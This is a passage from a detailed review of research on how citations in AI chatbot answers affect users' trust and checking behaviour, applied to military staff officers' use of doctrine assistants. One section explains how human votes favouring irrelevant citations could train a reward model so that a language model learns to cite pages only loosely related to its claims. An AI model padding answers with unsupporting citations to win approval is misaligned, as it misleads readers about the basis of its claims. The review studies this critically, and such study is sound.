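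Opening the source may have a stronger effect. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park with only six participants, used working links to unrelated pages. Participants who opened a source adopted 16% of answers when it was unrelated and 58% when it matched.

A staff officer who finds one bad reference might likewise keep trusting the assistant's other answers. That would be reasonable if the error was a rare slip, but not if the assistant's whole collection was out of date, because the next answer would probably have the same problem.

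### Trust as not monitoring, and social proof

Ding and colleagues based their predictions on two theories. The first comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust as the opposite of monitoring. In the paper's example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't supervise the repair. Similarly, someone who trusts a chatbot's answer doesn't check its citations. The theory predicts that people who check will report less trust, and in this experiment they did.

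The second theory is the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle of social proof, which holds that people use others' behavior as a guide to their own. A citation suggests that somebody else supports the answer, so it should raise trust even if the reader never opens the source.

The main result fits both theories. Participants may have trusted cited answers because somebody appeared to endorse them, or because the citations let participants check the answers, whether or not they did.

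The result for five citations fits poorly with social proof, under which five endorsements should increase trust more than one. The researchers' suggestion that one citation is enough could reconcile the result with the theory, but they made it after seeing the result.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by showing some people the name of a respected source with no link and others a working link with no name. If names alone raised trust, social proof would be the better explanation. This matters to a military staff because a commander who sees "FM 5-0" on a slide has no link to open.

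### Did checking lower trust?

The abstract also reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations". Participants chose whether to check, so this result doesn't show that checking caused the decrease, although the wording suggests it did. Some may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as Baier's theory predicts. Others may have lost trust after seeing a strange address, and some people may be more suspicious in general and more inclined to check.

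The analysis can't separate these explanations. The regression in the supplement predicts checking from trust, not the reverse. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to open the source before rating the answer. Until then, the result gives a headquarters no reason to expect that making officers open citations will lower their trust.

### Ten ratings from each person

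The statistical tests appear to treat the 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, although about 300 people gave ten each. None of the researchers' commands in the supplement groups ratings by participant. One generous person can add ten high ratings to a group, so the results are less certain than they seem.

The problem gets worse the more similar each person's ratings are. If two ratings by the same person have correlation ρ, the standard error for a comparison between groups grows by a factor of about √(1 + 9ρ). The paper does not give ρ, but an invented value of 0.3 would make the factor 1.9.

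| Effect | Size divided by reported standard error | The same with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Having a citation (+0.394) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Citation is random (−0.268) | 3.1 | 1.6 |

By the usual standard, an effect is significant if this ratio is above about 2. The increase from having a citation would meet that standard but the penalty for random citations would not, which is another reason to think the penalty may be due to chance.

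### Questions with nothing at stake

Participants chose their own questions, and nothing depended on the answers. The site's example question was how far the Earth is from the Moon. The researchers did not grade the answers, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted wrong answers more when they had citations.

The study also didn't measure reliance, because participants didn't have to use the answers for anything. Trust ratings and reliance can differ. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that showed the evidence for each claim lowered people's stated trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

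Participants gave higher ratings to answers to factual and political questions. Ding and colleagues suspect that people phrased political questions in a way that invited answers they already agreed with. A follow-up, *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), showed people screenshots of political answers that agreed or disagreed with their views. Agreement raised trust, but citations had no significant effect among the 66 people in the analysis. Citations may therefore matter less to an officer who already has a firm opinion about a plan than to one looking up an unfamiliar procedure.

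Higher stakes may also make people more careful. In *When Should I Trust This?*, an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found that participants were skeptical on medical questions whether or not the chatbot displayed its sources or confidence level. Across gardening, mathematics and medicine, these indicators had a small initial effect on trust, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. A staff officer planning a river crossing may be just as skeptical, but will often have to issue the order before learning whether the answer was right.

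## Li and Aral: valid and invalid links in a national sample

Ding and colleagues had too few participants to show whether random citations raise trust as much as valid ones do. A week after that survey, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began a similar test with about 16 times as many people. *Human Trust in AI Search* reports the results for 4,927 US adults recruited on Prolific between 20 March and 2 April 2024. Li and Aral preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

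### The same answers with and without links

In January 2024 Li and Aral entered nine queries into Google and saved its AI Overviews, the language-model summaries shown above the search results. Five queries were policy debates, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The other four concerned national problems and included "jobs replaced by ai" and "how often do adults need vaccines". Every participant read the same text for all nine answers, in random order.

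The researchers randomly divided participants into six groups. One group of 814 people saw the AI answers without links, and another of 785 saw them with clickable links. A third group of 842 saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result, with a false statement that no AI had written it. The other three groups saw the answers with different additions, such as colored highlighting of uncertain statements.

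After each answer, participants rated how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, on a scale from 1 to 7. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five to get a trust score. People who scored an answer high on one item tended to score it high on the others, so the average is a reasonably consistent measure. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with an interested friend. Staff officers often pass answers on to each other, so this rating may be more relevant to them than the trust score, although it measures only what people said they would do.

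In the group with links, three of each person's nine answers contained an invalid link. Li and Aral had replaced only one link in each of these answers. The replacement was broken on five topics and opened an irrelevant page on two. Li and Aral could compare each person's ratings of answers with and without an invalid link, so it didn't matter that some people rate everything generously.

Li and Aral left the other two topics out of this comparison because Google's own answers were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The vaccine answer recommended regular boosters for people aged 19 to 26, while the article it cited gave a much wider age range.

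### A small increase in trust

The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in trust | Difference in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer with links, against the same answer without | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | +0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) |
| Text labeled as ordinary search, against the same text labeled as AI | +0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) | +0.14 (0.09 to 0.20) |
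| Answer with one invalid link, against an answer with only valid links | −0.02 (−0.05 to +0.01) | −0.01 (−0.06 to +0.04) |

Links raised trust by 0.09 points, as if just under half of the participants had raised one of their five ratings by one step. Relative to the spread of the ratings, this is less than half the effect that Ding and colleagues found.

The intervals in the first two rows are too narrow because, as in Ding and colleagues' analysis, the standard errors treat all the ratings as independent, although each person gave nine. Li and Aral also ran a test that avoids this problem. They reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often the reshuffled groups differed by as much as the real ones. For links, this happened in 3.0% of reshuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing.

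Both results still narrowly meet the usual 5% standard. Working backwards from the 3.0% gives an interval for trust of roughly 0.01 to 0.17. Links probably raise trust, but the increase could be almost nothing or nearly twice the reported figure.

### What the missing difference can establish

Answers with an invalid link scored 0.02 points lower than answers with only valid links, but the difference was not significant. Li and Aral conclude that the increase in trust is "unaffected by whether the references and links are valid or invalid". This conclusion is too strong, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none.

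The interval excludes a penalty for invalid links as large as the 0.21 points that answers lost when participants read that few other users had found them helpful. But it includes a penalty of 0.05 points, which would cancel more than half of the 0.09-point increase from having links. An answer with invalid links might therefore gain as much trust as one with valid links, or less than half as much.

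The 0.02-point difference may be due entirely to chance. Li and Aral split the answers of three other groups in the same way and found differences of 0.01 to 0.03 points, even though the answers in each half were identical.

The result is much less certain for links to irrelevant pages, which Li and Aral tested on only two topics. The interval runs from −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant link might eliminate the increase in trust or more than double it. This is a serious gap for doctrine citations, because a link to the wrong manual usually opens an irrelevant page rather than an error.

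Li and Aral also changed only one link per answer, so nobody in the experiment saw an answer whose sources were all invented. An answer with one broken link and several good ones is still better supported than an answer with no links, so some of the extra trust was justified.

Participants could discover a bad link only by opening it, but they did react to differences they could see on the page. For example, they rated answers 0.34 points lower when the highlighting marked only the uncertain statements than when it also marked the well-supported ones. This suggests that they were reading the answers with some care and didn't know about the bad links.

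The inflation answer may be the experiment's clearest case of unwarranted trust, though an accidental one. Links significantly raised trust in the answer, although it was partly wrong and one of its sources was about the opposite problem. Anyone who read that source's title had good reason to trust the answer less.

### Differences by topic, education and label

Links significantly raised trust on three of the nine topics: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. They may also have raised trust on the other six. With about 800 people in each group, an increase of 0.09 points would reach significance only about a third of the time, so roughly three of the nine topics would show a significant effect even if links worked equally well on all of them. A separate test found that the effect on trust varied by topic (p = 0.03 after adjustment for multiple tests), but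 the effect on sharing did not (p = 0.38). The effect of links may well depend on the topic, but the experiment doesn't reliably show which topics matter.

The increase was larger among people without a college degree and among people who had not worked in technology. Li and Aral also say that links have more influence on people with less experience of generative AI, but they found no significant difference by how often people used it.

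Links also had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans. Democrats and Democratic leaners made up 58% of the sample and Republicans 24%, so the average national effect could be a little smaller. The sample matched the population well on gender and ethnicity, but only 9% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults.

People trusted the text less when they believed AI had written it, but the difference was only 0.04 points and could easily be chance, since the reshuffling test produced one as large 27% of the time. The evidence of an effect on sharing is stronger. The AI label lowered sharing scores by 0.14 points, and links raised them back by 0.12. Links may therefore undo much of the caution that the label creates. If the same happens on GenAI.mil, sources listed under an answer could weaken the effect of the Marine Corps' warning that outputs may be wrong.

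### More trust and more time on the page

Participants who saw links spent about 6 seconds longer on each answer, on pages that took around 50 seconds, and made 0.33 more clicks. The software counted every click on the page, including those for the six ratings, so we can't tell how many of the extra clicks opened a source.

Links raised both trust and engagement, which complicates the idea that people who trust an answer stop examining it. Across all the AI groups, people spent only about a second less on the page for each additional point of trust, and trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time. Some participants may have trusted an answer more because they had looked into it, while others may have been reassured by the links and spent the extra seconds reading the titles.

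People spent the extra time mostly on the first three answers. Li and Aral therefore checked whether people noticed an invalid link in the first answer, when they were paying the most attention. Trust in that answer was only 0.03 points lower when the link was invalid, although the interval is wide (−0.20 to +0.15). An officer who uses an assistant every day has read far more than three answers, and may look at its links even less.

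### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly, and it has apparently not been published in a journal. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) still cited it as a preprint in a version from August 2026 or later.

Warren and colleagues ran the most similar large test in June 2025, showing each participant one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Participants did not trust answers with source icons significantly more than answers with no indicator. But only about 1,000 participants saw one of these two versions, so the test would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found. Participants also couldn't click the icons.

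The type of question may explain some of the difference between studies. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people the same pair of answers before and after adding an explanation. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. Most of Li and Aral's queries were about contested policies, so their estimate may be too low for a factual question, such as which paragraph of a manual covers medical evacuation.

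Other evidence suggests that citations can help people tell good answers from bad ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset and cited the steps and results of its analysis. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims less accurate. They showed readers the basis for each claim, whereas readers have to follow a web link to look for it. A doctrine assistant could similarly display the cited paragraph beside its answer.

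### From a web link to a manual number

Li and Aral report no results for military personnel, so applying their findings to a staff officer is an inference. Staff officers differ from the national sample in some ways that suggest stronger effects and in others that suggest weaker ones.

An officer's training could make the effect smaller. US officers generally have degrees, and the increase was smaller among people with degrees. But a degree is a rough measure of how well someone knows doctrine, and an officer asking about an unfamiliar kind of operation may know little more about it than a civilian would. Many enlisted soldiers, who will also use VICTOR, don't have degrees.

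The effect could be larger for a field manual, because it has an official standing that a news site lacks. Readers may also trust a source because they recognize its name. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes research in which chatbot users often settled for a website name they recognized instead of asking who was behind the information. An officer who has heard the number "FM 5-0" since training could easily do the same.

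Some of that extra trust would be justified, because a controlled collection contains fewer bad sources than the web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a referendum. Expert reviewers objected to at least one source in over a third of the answers based on a web search, nearly always because they considered the source untrustworthy or irrelevant. This problem was less common in answers drawn from a curated collection. An officer is therefore right to trust a link to an Army collection more than a link to an unknown website, as long as somebody keeps the collection up to date.

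Li and Aral did not test superseded sources, which are harder to spot than broken links. If participants didn't react to broken links, officers seem even less likely to react to a superseded edition unless the assistant shows its date or status.

Aral and colleagues recommend a "two-click rule" for important decisions, under which people open at least two of the primary sources behind an AI answer. A headquarters that did this would catch broken links and many irrelevant ones. It would miss an outdated rule if the two sources were the old manual and a lesson that quoted it, so the second click would be better used to check the Army's list of current publications.

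## Search Arena and SciArena: when readers prefer irrelevant citations and when they do not

Li and Aral's participants rated one answer at a time, and only two topics had a link to an irrelevant page. On the websites Search Arena and SciArena, people read two answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and researchers then compare the citations in the winning and losing answers. Search Arena is open to anyone, and its users favored answers with more irrelevant citations about as much as answers with more supporting ones. SciArena's answers draw on scientific papers, and the researchers who voted there preferred citations that supported the text.

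### How Search Arena turns votes into weights

A visitor to Search Arena types a question, and two anonymous AI models answer it side by side, usually after searching the web. The visitor can pick either answer, call a tie or reject both. *Search Arena* analyzes 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks in spring 2025. Visitors could click the citations, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

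A vote records which answer one person preferred, and that answer may not be the more accurate one. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

To find out what voters liked, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into scores. It gives each AI model a strength and each feature of an answer a weight:

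chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = (strength of A − strength of B) + weight × (amount of the feature in A − amount in B)

The analysis includes model strengths because a good model may both write better answers and cite more. Without them, the measured effect of citations would include some of the effect of the model's general quality. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the original Chatbot Arena, used the same method to separate the effects of length and formatting from model quality.

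The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the citations. It split each answer into claims, paired each claim with the web page cited for it, and labeled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. This was expensive, so they did it for only 780 conversations. They then counted each kind of citation in each answer and added the three counts to the regression.

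### The coefficients as win rates

If two models are equally strong and one answer has one unit more of a feature with a coefficient of 0.29, then s is 0.29 and that answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.29)), or about 57%, so the coefficient does not mean a 29-point advantage. The paper describes the differences only as "normalized", so one unit in the table is assumed to be one standard deviation, the usual choice.

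| One unit more of | Search Arena coefficient | Win rate | SciArena coefficient | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 57% | 0.155 | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% | −0.154 (includes contradicting) | 46% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | – | Counted with irrelevant | – |
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55% | 0.039 | 51% |
| Length | 0.334 | 58% | 0.141 | 54% |

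On Search Arena, an answer with more irrelevant citations would win about 57 of 100 contests against an otherwise equal answer, compared with 50 by chance.

*Search Arena* concludes that users "do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations". This is too strong, for the same reason as Li and Aral's conclusion about invalid links. By a rough calculation from the 780 conversations, the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations each have a margin of error of at least 0.14, and the difference between them has a margin of at least 0.2. Irrelevant citations are probably associated with more votes, but the increase per unit could be much smaller than for supporting citations.

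Equal coefficients also don't mean that one irrelevant citation adds as much to s as one supporting citation, because the standard deviations of the two counts may differ. If a standard deviation were four supporting citations but two irrelevant ones (invented numbers), each supporting citation would add about 0.07 to s and each irrelevant one about 0.14.

The result for contradicting citations is hard to interpret. Models probably cite pages that contradict their claims much less often than irrelevant pages. If most pairs contain no contradicting citations, the regression could miss even a strong dislike of them among readers.

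### What the labels may have got wrong

Human experts checked some of Gemini's labels, but the paper gives no accuracy figure. Labeling errors would make the effects of the two kinds of citation look more alike than they are. Suppose each supporting citation adds 0.10 to s and each irrelevant one adds nothing. If 30% of the citations labeled irrelevant actually support the claim, and 10% of those labeled supporting do not, the estimated coefficients would be about 0.03 for irrelevant citations and 0.09 for supporting ones. That gap is still easy to see, so labeling errors would have to be very common to explain coefficients as close as 0.27 and 0.29.

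The researchers told Gemini to label a citation "irrelevant" only if the page was "completely irrelevant" to the claim, but gave it no label for partial support. When they looked at examples, they found sources only loosely related to the claim, and claims that went slightly beyond what the source said. Many of the "irrelevant" citations were therefore near misses, much closer to the Army fact sheet on annual training than to Ding and colleagues' page about houseplants. A near miss can still be useful to a reader, so preferring one is more reasonable than the label implies.

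The researchers also left out samples whose pages they could not retrieve, so Search Arena provides no evidence about broken links, which Li and Aral tested.

Length may be a bigger problem than the labels. Longer answers usually make more claims and so have more citations of every kind, and Search Arena users liked longer answers. The paper does not mention adjusting for length in the regression on supporting and irrelevant citations, so part of the 0.27 may reflect a preference for longer answers. More citations can also be a sign of more research, which benefits the reader. One of Perplexity's models won 64% of its contests when set to draw on more search results and 58% on a medium setting. On the higher setting, it cited more sources but also had more information to use in its answers.

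The researchers call their analysis "purely correlational", but in a side test on the general-purpose Text Arena, they hid the citations to keep them from swaying votes. Users chose a Gemini model with web search 143 times and the same model without it 156 times. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, models with search beat that Gemini model without search by 126 votes to 90. The visible citations may have helped, but Search Arena users also ask more questions that need current information, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

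### Researchers judging scientific answers

*SciArena* uses the same kind of contest for questions such as how DNA methylation affects ripening fruit. Its first voters were 102 graduate and doctoral students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. The website retrieves 30 passages from papers and gives them to both models. It also removes bold type and bullet points from the answers so that formatting doesn't influence the votes.

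SciArena sampled 3,000 votes and used the language model o4-mini to label the citations. Answers with more supporting citations won more often, while those with more irrelevant or contradicting citations won less often. The total number of citations hardly mattered. The association between irrelevant citations and winning was −0.154 here, compared with 0.27 on Search Arena. With 3,000 votes the margin of error is roughly 0.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

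But the two numbers measure different things, because SciArena merged irrelevant and contradicting citations into one group. If researchers disliked contradicting citations and were indifferent to irrelevant ones, the merged coefficient would still be negative. The result therefore shows that researchers disliked the group as a whole, but not whether they disliked irrelevant citations.

The labels differ too. Gemini compared one claim with a whole web page, while o4-mini compared an answer's statement about a paper with text from that paper. The same loosely related source could easily pass one test and fail the other.

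### Fewer citations, from more sources

In August 2026 Yu Hou and colleagues published a closer analysis of the SciArena votes, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They used 12,249 comparisons with a clear winner and accounted for each answer's length, unique content and model. They measured the number of citations and the diversity of citations separately, defining diversity as the Shannon entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. Six citations to one paper score 0, six split evenly between two papers score 1, and six to six different papers score about 2.6.

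An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). One standard deviation more diversity made it 1.8 points more likely to win, though the interval runs from almost zero to 3.5. The age of the cited papers had no significant effect.

The negative effect of extra citations probably differs from the small positive coefficient that the SciArena team found because the two analyses held different things constant. When diversity stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat sources that the answer has already cited. Hou and colleagues therefore seem to have found only that researchers dislike repetition, not that they dislike citations in general.

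This measure of diversity counts documents, which can share an origin. An answer citing five of Curveball's reports once each would get the highest possible score for five citations, although all five came from one man.

Hou and colleagues also studied 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions that 31 annotators at PhD level had judged. Diversity again raised a response's chance of winning, and more citations again lowered it. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatched references lowered the chance by 10 points (3 to 17). A reference counted as mismatched if a marker in the text had no entry in the reference list or an entry had no marker, regardless of whether the source was relevant.

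A reader can spot a missing entry without opening anything. The kind of website cited is also visible, and Search Arena users slightly favored technology sites and blogs and slightly disfavored Wikipedia. Both results fit Li and Aral's experiment, in which people reacted to visible differences but showed no clear reaction to bad links.

### Why the two groups may differ

Access to sources is the weakest of the four likely explanations. Voters on both websites could reach the cited material, and neither paper reports how much of it the voters read. Ease of access may still matter, because a researcher who knows a paper from its author and year can judge the citation without opening it.

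Expertise, which includes that recognition, is a more plausible explanation. The SciArena team examined answers that had done unexpectedly badly and found that claims conflicting with the cited papers were among the common failures. A second expert agreed with the first in 82% of SciArena cases. Agreement on Search Arena was lower, at 68%, although the two checks used different procedures. Hou and colleagues warn, however, that even experts can make "lazy or heuristic assessments" of citations.

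Search Arena and SciArena differ in their tasks at least as much as in their users. Someone who asks about the state of research wants the literature itself, so citing the wrong paper makes part of the answer wrong. Fewer than a fifth of Search Arena's questions were simple factual lookups, and many asked for product comparisons or advice. Someone choosing a laptop may welcome a loosely related link. SciArena also gives both models the same passages, so extra citations can't indicate a wider search.

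Differences in method could produce part of the gap even if the two groups had the same preferences. SciArena merged two categories, and the two projects labeled citations differently. Expertise and task probably also contribute, but nobody has separated their effects. That would take an experiment in which experts and non-experts judge the same pairs of answers, with supporting and irrelevant citations assigned at random.

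### Which group a staff officer resembles

Staff officers have much in common with SciArena's researchers. Officers study a professional literature, recognize manuals by number and know that some sources outrank others. If an assistant is limited to an Army collection, its sources are also more like SciArena's fixed set of passages than the open web.

But the SciArena voters were researchers judging answers in their own fields, while an officer is likely to need an assistant most for an unfamiliar kind of operation. An infantry officer asking about electromagnetic warfare may be more like a Search Arena user, especially on GenAI.mil, where a web search can supply the sources. The SciArena voters had also received an hour of training, and they did not face an officer's deadline for issuing an order.

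The type of question may matter as well. On Search Arena, the number of citations affected readers' preferences most when the question asked for analysis, and had no significant effect when it asked for guidance, such as troubleshooting. If the same is true of military users, extra citations would have little influence on a soldier repairing a vehicle and more on a planner comparing two courses of action. This is an inference, since neither website reports results for them.

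Unlike the voters in both groups, an officer sees only one answer. A voter who prefers answer A to answer B may still distrust both, and loses nothing by choosing badly. The votes therefore don't measure how much anyone would rely on the preferred answer.

### How votes can teach a model to cite

Developers can use votes like these to train models, in three steps:

1. They collect pairs of answers and record which one people preferred.
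2. They train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, by minimizing −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser.
3. They train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

If voters favor answers with irrelevant citations, the reward model can learn to give those answers higher scores. With Search Arena's coefficients, a unit of irrelevant citations would raise the score by 0.27 and a unit of supporting ones by 0.29. Finding a page that proves a claim is harder than finding one on roughly the same subject, so the language model could gain nearly as much by citing pages that are only on the same subject. A doctrine assistant trained this way might answer the question about planning time correctly and then cite three manuals that mention planning but not the one-third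 rule.

LMArena, the organization that runs Search Arena, wrote in 2024 that developers optimize most language models with a reward model or an AI judge that approximates human preference. It also claims that each vote it collects "has shaped real-world AI performance and development", though it has an interest in saying so. Even developers who do not train on votes have a reason to add citations if they want a high place on the leaderboard. When the Search Arena team adjusted for length, number of citations and type of source, the models' scores moved closer together.

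None of the three papers reports training a model on the votes and then counting its citations, so they don't show whether the votes have made any model cite more or cite worse. The companies behind GenAI.mil's assistants could have used such votes, but the papers give no evidence about the versions on GenAI.mil.

Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the SciArena pairs, and one of them, Skywork, favored answers with fewer citations. Its developers had trained it specifically as a reward model. One standard deviation more citations made Skywork 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer, so training a model against Skywork might lead it to cite less. The number of citations had a small or insignificant effect on the other three judges' choices, but they strongly favored longer answers.

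The same judges were poor at detecting links to the wrong page. When Hou and colleagues swapped the web addresses in a reference list so that titles no longer matched their links, the judges' preference for the answer fell by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for two of the four judges. The judges could not open the sources. Training a model on their preferences would therefore do little to make its links correct.

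The Search Arena team suggests combining votes with objective measures, such as whether the cited source supports the claim. If the Army uses ratings from VICTOR's first users to improve the tool, it could combine them with checks that each cited manual supports the claim and is the current edition. An answer that cited a superseded manual would then earn no reward for the citation, even if readers liked it.

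## Whether people open cited sources, and what happens when they do

Estimates of how often people check cited sources range from about 1% to 38%, mostly because studies measure different things. Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over the citations in 9.77% of cited answers. Other researchers have counted clicks or questions to the chatbot, or asked people about their habits. Votes for one answer over another don't measure how often people open the sources.

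Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data from 900 US adults who agreed to share it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants while software recorded the students' mouse movements. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) logged clicks during an experiment with 308 people.

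*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied what users typed next in saved chatbot conversations. The other two figures come from surveys. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users.

| Study | What counts as a check | How often |
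|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Clicking a source inside Google's AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovering over a reference, or clicking it | About 22% and 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |
| Biswas and Lin | Asking the chatbot for support, or disputing its answer | 28.7% of replies to a checkable claim |
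| Ryser and colleagues | Saying that one always verifies, by any method | 38% of people |
| Warren and colleagues | Saying that one always verifies, by any method | 1.4% of people |

### Clicks and hovers

The Pew figure covers ordinary searching, when people often have no reason to check anything. Someone who wants a shop's opening hours can read the summary and leave. Ouyang and Narechania's students had to judge whether an answer was accurate, and Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer a question themselves. People clicked more often in the studies where they had more reason to. But the links also differed. Kim and colleagues listed three full web addresses under the answer, which are hard to miss.

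Journalists have also misread the Pew figure. The Decoder's headline, *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, describes it as a share of users, while Slashdot's article *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* gives it as a share of visits. The share of people who ever click must be higher. Someone who sees 20 summaries in a month, with a 1% chance of opening a source each time, has an 18% chance of opening at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

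AI summaries may also reduce clicks on ordinary search results. According to The Decoder, Pew tracked nearly 69,000 searches, and people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those with a summary and 15% of those without. Google doesn't add summaries at random, so differences in what people searched for may explain part of the gap.

The ChatGPT click rates in Ouyang and Narechania's paper are hard to interpret because it's unclear whether they are percentages of answers or of individual references. If students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, since ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in the tests. But 12% could also be the share of answers in which students clicked any reference, which would mean they opened none for about seven answers in eight.

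Hover and click rates stayed below 25% for all nine assistants, but the students' average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even for assistants whose references were less accurate. With only 12 students, one or two who habitually checked references could change the rates a lot. The software also couldn't detect when a student read a source's name on the screen without moving the mouse.

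### What people say they do

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verify a chatbot's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Warren and colleagues found that only 1.4% of people said they always verify, and 3.9% said they never do.

The difference between 38% and 1.4% probably has more to do with the surveys than with the people. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Their questionnaire was about hallucinations and included an example of one, so respondents may have wanted to appear careful. Some said they always verified outputs but also admitted accepting the chatbot's summaries uncritically. Warren and colleagues used a panel chosen to resemble US adults and asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking online or asking an expert.

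None of these studies both surveyed and observed the same people, so the gap between 38% and Pew's 1% doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. People can also verify an answer without opening its links. Looking up more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot provided were among the most common checks that Warren and colleagues' respondents reported. Ryser and colleagues also count checking an answer against one's own knowledge as verification. An officer who does this may honestly report verifying every answer, but an officer who learned the previous edition of a manual would accept an outdated rule and reject a current one.

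Of the US respondents, 52.2% said they double-check information before sharing it. That is encouraging for staff work, which officers nearly always pass on. But a commander who receives a slide may assume that its author has checked the reference, when the author may have been too rushed to do so. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click a source, but probably not in a rush, because it would mean extra work. Another said a link made it seem like the chatbot "actually went in and did research", and a reader who believes that has less reason to open the link.

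The Marine Corps requires users to verify outputs before official use. If a headquarters measured compliance by asking its staff, they would probably overstate how often they verify.

### Asking the chatbot instead

A user who doubts an answer can also type "What is your source?" Biswas and Lin looked for such replies in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of English-language conversations. About three quarters of the exchanges contained a checkable claim or recommendation and a user reply that engaged with it. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for support or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging").

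Requests for evidence were less common than that total suggests. After accepting one answer, users responded to the next by asking for support or confirmation 8.2% of the time and by disputing it 10.1% of the time. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with its label for 89% of the sampled replies it had classed as checking. The reviewer looked only at replies the model had put in each category, so the number of checks it missed is unknown.

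Asking the chatbot to verify its answer is a weaker check than opening the source, because the system that made the error may repeat it. If VICTOR took a rule from a superseded manual, asking "Are you sure?" could lead it to retrieve the same manual and give the officer the same outdated answer.

In many of these conversations, users may have had nothing to open. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address, though this figure may be too low because the saved conversations can omit links that users saw on the screen. Another 31.9% figure, for answers that appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority, is too high because the word patterns that Biswas and Lin used were right in only about two thirds of a small sample. Even so, a chatbot can easily write a phrase like "according to doctrine" without giving the reader a document to check.

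Both this study and the click data suggest that a few people do most of the checking. Biswas and Lin found that in the tenth of longer conversations where users challenged answers most often, they questioned or disputed at least 70% of them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one for every sourced answer. The 68 participants who opened a source for at least three of their four sourced answers accounted for 78% of all checked answers.

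If staff officers also vary in how often they check citations, an average checking rate is a poor guide to whether the citations in a particular order were checked. Whether a bad citation gets through might depend on which officer drafted the paragraph, and two headquarters with the same average could let through very different numbers of errors.

### An experiment in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers

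Kim and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence in favor of displaying sources. They preregistered their design and analysis and recruited US adults on Prolific in August 2024. With help from a fictional assistant called Theta, each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

The researchers wanted questions that people would need help with, so they tried 32 on a separate group of 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer from Theta gave the right one.

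Each of Theta's answers was either right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, in random order, so Theta was wrong half the time. Participants weren't told this or whether their own answers were right. They could open the sources but were told not to search the web themselves.

The main outcome was agreement, the share of cases in which a participant's final answer matched Theta's, which is a direct measure of reliance.

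| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
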